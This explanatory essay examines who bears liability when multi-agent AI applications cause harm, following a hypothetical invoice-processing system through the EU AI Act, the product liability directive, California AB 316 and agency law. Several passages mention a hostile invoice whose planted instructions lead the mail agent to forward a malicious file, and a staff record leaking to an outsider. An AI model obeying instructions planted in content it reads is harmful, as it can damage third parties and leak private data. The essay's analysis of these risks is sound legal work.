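| Deploying company | Invoice company | Its own logs, the purpose of each task and the resulting harm | Permissions, approvals and whether to run the application |
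| Data or tool supplier | Maker of the payment software | The requests its software receives | Which requests the software accepts |

The party that could fix a fault often doesn't know about it. Vendor B could train its model to read smudged figures better, but it has no record of which amounts turned out to be wrong, and the invoice company that has this record can't retrain the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the same imbalance, in which model providers have more technical expertise but can't fully anticipate the risks that arise once someone gives the model particular tools and permissions.

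### Where one company's control ends

A company's control also depends on who runs the agents that its own agents interact with. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The invoice application falls into this category even though vendors run the models, because Reid and colleagues treat a company and its model vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The company can cut any link or stop the whole run.

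In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. Suppose the invoice company joins a purchasing platform where its agents negotiate with suppliers' agents. The participants sign an agreement that can cover how they configure their agents, how they settle disputes and who pays for harm. The platform can enforce message formats and check identities. The invoice company still controls its own agents, but it can't inspect a supplier's agent. It also can't reverse an order or recall data by itself once the supplier has received it. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, although people still negotiate for the suppliers.

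In an open environment, agents interact without a governing body or shared agreement, as would happen if an unknown firm's agent wrote to the invoice company's inbox. Reid and colleagues recommend distrust by default, so the invoice company should contain and verify every such interaction. If something goes wrong, the company has no contract with the other firm and has to rely on general law.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

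The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, assigns duties by role. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If the invoice company commissions the application from the integrator and runs it under its own name, the company may be both provider and deployer. Vendors A and B have separate duties as providers of general-purpose models.

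Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems, which need risk management, logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy. Invoice processing usually isn't high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common business agents by the laws they trigger and lists invoice agents mainly under data protection law. An invoice agent would become high-risk if it assessed people's creditworthiness.

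A change of use can move the provider's duties to another company. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). Suppose job applications arrive in the same inbox as invoices, and the invoice company tells the inbox agent to rank the applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the invoice company would take over the provider's duties, and the agent vendor would no longer have them.

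The vendor would still have to cooperate. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a 2026 amendment specifies that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers should not adapt its agent for high-risk uses. A company planning such a change should therefore check the vendor's terms first, since it might otherwise take on a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

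Companies that supply only tools or data are harder to fit into these roles. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with suppliers of tools, components and models that specify, among other things, what information the suppliers must share. Some open-source suppliers are exempt. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts will produce enough cooperation and think tool suppliers may be the hardest part of the many-hands problem.

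### Several agents under a law about systems

The Act regulates AI systems, which it defines by what they do. It does not define "agent", but an agent counts as an AI system because it works out from its input how to act on its surroundings. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent runs on another company's model, the Act regulates both the model and the system, which may have different providers.

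The definition leaves open whether a group of agents counts as one system or several. The five invoice agents serve one purpose under one company's name, so it seems natural to treat them as a single system. The inbox agent is also a system by itself, because its vendor sells it separately. Both descriptions can be true, because one system can contain another.

Responsibility is less clear when the invoice company's agents negotiate with a supplier's agent. Each side has a provider, but no company has marketed the combination or put it into service. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's roles are too narrow for this case, because no single participant has the information needed to understand such a system. They suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already report.

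Nannini and colleagues recommend that a provider begin by listing its agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, instead of trying to classify its architecture. For the invoice application, this list would show that a staff record can reach an outsider, regardless of how many systems lawyers consider the application to be.

The Act also gives victims no right to sue. Regulators can order changes, withdraw a system from the market or impose fines, but someone seeking compensation has to rely on other laws.

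### Which dates apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The table also gives the dates of two liability laws discussed below.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California's AB 316, on defences in AI cases |
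| 27 July 2026 | The amendments to the EU AI Act |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and rules on marking AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for EU countries to adopt the new product liability rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

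The new bans concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect an invoice application. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and the postponement gives a company that ranks job applicants another 16 months before they do. Data protection law and the Act's earlier provisions apply in the meantime. In June 2026, the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

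### Which losses the EU's new product liability rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable to pay compensation for harm from defective products, even if they weren't careless. It explicitly counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. An AI system's provider counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that develops a product for its own use, which could include the invoice company if it built the application itself.

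The directive applies to products marketed or first used after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older ones. But if a company substantially modifies an AI system, the modified version counts as newly supplied under the directive. An invoice application from 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial modification.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm they suffer. Suppose a hostile invoice leads the mail agent to forward a malicious file to a self-employed designer who works for the company. The file ruins the designer's laptop and deletes everything on it.

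| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Designer's laptop, used at work and at home | Yes |
| Cost of recovering the designer's family photos | Yes |
| Designer's client files | No, because the data have a professional use |
| Invoice company's $3,000 overpayment | No, because the claimant is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| Employee's privacy after the staff record leaked | No, unless the leak caused medically recognised harm to health |

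The directive therefore does not cover most of the harms an invoice application is likely to cause. The employee may still have a claim under data protection law, and the company may have one under its contracts.

### Sound parts in a defective whole

The directive suits a chain of suppliers fairly well for the harms it does cover. The designer could claim against the manufacturer of the whole application and against the maker of a component whose defect made the application defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be liable for all of it. The company that pays can then seek money from the others under national law.

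*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that product liability is poorly suited to cases where every component works as specified, because there may be no defective component to blame. The leaked staff record is an example, since the records agent and the mail agent both did what the company had built them to do.

The objection is weaker against the new directive, because the whole application can be defective even if each part is sound. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A component maker can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product. If the integrator linked the mail agent to strangers' invoices without a check, the model vendor could use this defence, but the integrator could not.

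An attacker's involvement wouldn't reduce the designer's compensation. If the application is defective because it follows planted instructions too readily, the manufacturer remains fully liable even though the attacker wrote them.

The objection remains strong when two companies' agents connect at run time. The directive makes a manufacturer responsible for components whose integration it authorised or consented to. Making a connection technically possible doesn't by itself count as consent. A vendor therefore isn't automatically responsible for every agent that its own agent can exchange messages with.

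### Evidence that the defendant holds

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be hard for the designer, who has no access to the application's logs. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes the product is defective.

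The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely. The designer wouldn't have to explain how the agents work. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, which gives a manufacturer a reason to keep good records.

A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so an integrator can't hand over logs that only vendor B has. The designer could sue both companies, but would first have to find out that vendor B was involved.

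A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but companies can agree how to divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer can agree to waive its right to recover money from a small software supplier. The injured person can still claim from both companies.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

American law has no equivalent national rule for AI, but under *California AB 316* (2025), a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". An analysis by the California Legislature gives the example of a misdiagnosis, where a defendant might otherwise argue that it was not responsible because the system acted independently.

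AB 316 covers every company in a chain that developed, modified or used the AI. It stops them from blaming the AI for the harm, but it doesn't make any of them liable. A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that another company was more at fault. In the case of the leaked staff record, vendor B could say that it had no way of knowing what the records agent could read. The invoice company could say that the integrator should have limited the mail agent.

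### Agents and subagents in law

The law already has rules for people who act through others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of the common law, defines a subagent as someone an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for a principal. The agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so these rules don't apply to an orchestrator and its sub-agents, even though they seem to fit. The orchestrator can't be responsible to anyone. When it passes a task to the payments agent, legally the invoice company is using its software.

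The rules can apply to the companies instead. If the integrator acts on the invoice company's behalf and under its control, it may be legally responsible for the conduct of the agent vendor it appoints to do part of the work. Many suppliers don't fit this description because they are independent contractors or just sell a product.

An AI agent can't be culpable. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that if liability depended mainly on culpability, the companies that design and operate agents might escape it by pointing to the agents' autonomy. Some legal scholars would hold AI agents directly accountable under certain conditions, but a victim would gain little from this unless someone also gave the agent money or insurance to pay with.

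*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes corporate law as a model for groups of agents, because it holds the firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. The analogy fits the invoice application well, since its agents all serve one company. It fits a purchasing platform less well, because the agents belong to companies with competing interests and there is no single firm to hold liable for the group.

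In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision supports holding the deploying company responsible to its customers. But it came from a small-claims tribunal, which didn't consider whether a software supplier should share the cost.

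A software vendor can face a claim from someone who was never its customer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him at many employers. In 2024, the judge allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. In 2025, the court let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of a larger group. These rulings didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated. They also interpreted anti-discrimination statutes, so they may not help a supplier whose confidential prices leaked.

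### Dividing a $900,000 loss

Suppose the application sends the packaging firm's confidential prices to a competitor, and the firm loses a $900,000 contract to that competitor. The EU directive doesn't cover a business's lost contract, so the firm sues under ordinary national or state law. The court finds the integrator 50 percent at fault, the invoice company 30 percent, and the vendor of the inbox agent 20 percent. The vendor is insolvent and can't pay anything.

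Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, and the packaging firm bears the loss of whatever the vendor can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the firm can demand the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then settle the division among themselves. If the law spreads the insolvent company's share in proportion to fault, each solvent company ultimately bears:

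loss × own share / total share of solvent companies

The integrator therefore bears $900,000 × 0.5 / 0.8 = $562,500.

| Party | Share of fault | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 50% | $450,000 | $562,500 |
| Invoice company | 30% | $270,000 | $337,500 |
| Agent vendor (insolvent) | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| **Packaging firm recovers** | | **$720,000** | **$900,000** |

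Under several liability, the victim bears the vendor's missing $180,000, although it had no say in choosing the vendor. Under joint liability, the companies that chose to work with the vendor bear that loss, which gives them a reason to check its finances or require it to carry insurance.

The last column depends on how the law treats the missing share. If the integrator pays the full $900,000 and can recover only the invoice company's original 30 percent, it would get back $270,000 and bear the remaining $630,000.

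Joint liability can also be harsh. If the integrator were insolvent too, the invoice company would have to pay the entire $900,000 even though it was only 30 percent at fault.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, proposes joint liability for negligent deployers and users of generative AI. Under such a rule, jurors might find an innocent company at fault to ensure that the victim is paid. The study concludes that jurors are unlikely to do this to deployers, although mock jurors don't face the pressures of a real trial. It also cites precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally limit negligent defendants to their own shares of the damages but keep joint liability for some environmental harms, such as toxic spills in Nevada.

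### Strict liability for the deployer

One way to simplify these disputes is to make the deploying company liable for any harm its application causes, even if it wasn't careless. The packaging firm could then sue the invoice company it already does business with, without having to learn which vendor made which agent. The invoice company would have a strong reason to limit permissions and choose suppliers carefully, and could try to recover its costs from those suppliers.

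However, the invoice company might then pay for a flaw in vendor B's model that no reasonable test would have revealed. Vendor B would have less reason to fix the flaw, especially if its contract capped its own liability. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software providers have sometimes shifted risk onto their customers. Strict liability for deployers works better if they can recover their costs from the supplier that could have prevented the harm.

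### Fault shared by control

A court could instead divide liability according to what each company could have changed. Vendor B would be liable for its model, the integrator for the links and the invoice company for the permissions. This approach gives each supplier a reason to fix its own part, and the argument for it resembles the one for having accountable owners inside a company.

The victim, though, would have to prove who controlled what, using evidence scattered among several companies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* goes further and claims that when a fault spreads through well-behaved agents, there is no proximate cause, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the harm for tort law to hold someone liable. The claim seems too strong, because if the danger was foreseeable, a court could treat the decision to connect the agents without a check as the proximate cause.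 The claim is more convincing when agents from several companies find one another at run time.

If liability depends on control, operators might also avoid liability by failing to control their programs, a concern raised in Kolt's article. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a company should have controlled. The invoice company couldn't then excuse a wrong payment by saying it had never compared invoices with purchase orders.

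### Contracts and insurance

Companies can also decide in advance who will pay for losses. The invoice company's contract with the agent vendor could state which losses the vendor must reimburse and require notice before a model changes, access to logs after an incident, and a minimum level of insurance. The companies know their own business better than a court does, and they can set a price that reflects the risk each one accepts.

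The packaging firm has signed none of these contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that an outsider's remedy, if any, usually comes from the common law. It adds that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, has left open how contracts between companies interact with such claims when several AI agents are involved. A powerful vendor may insist on terms that leave its customers with most of the risk, regardless of what each party can control.

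Insurance can protect an outsider when contracts alone would not. If the agent vendor had carried $180,000 of suitable cover, the packaging firm would have recovered everything even under several liability. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and Reid and colleagues report that data on real agent failures are still scarce. They also warn that one flaw can recur in every copy of an agent. An insurer that covers a thousand users of the same inbox agent could therefore face a thousand claims at once, whereas ordinary accidents are spread more evenly.

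These approaches can work together, because an outsider's claim is separate from how the companies divide the costs. The invoice company could be liable to outsiders for the full loss, then recover from each supplier according to what that supplier controlled. Contracts would secure the evidence needed for that recovery, and insurance would cover suppliers that couldn't pay. The EU directive has a similar structure for the harms it covers, except that the victim's claim is against manufacturers. This arrangement seems fairer than leaving the victim to investigate the whole chain, but it depends on someone having assembled the application. If the invoice company's agents and an unknown firm's agent jointly cause a loss in an open environment, neither company assembled the combination, and it is unclear which should pay first.
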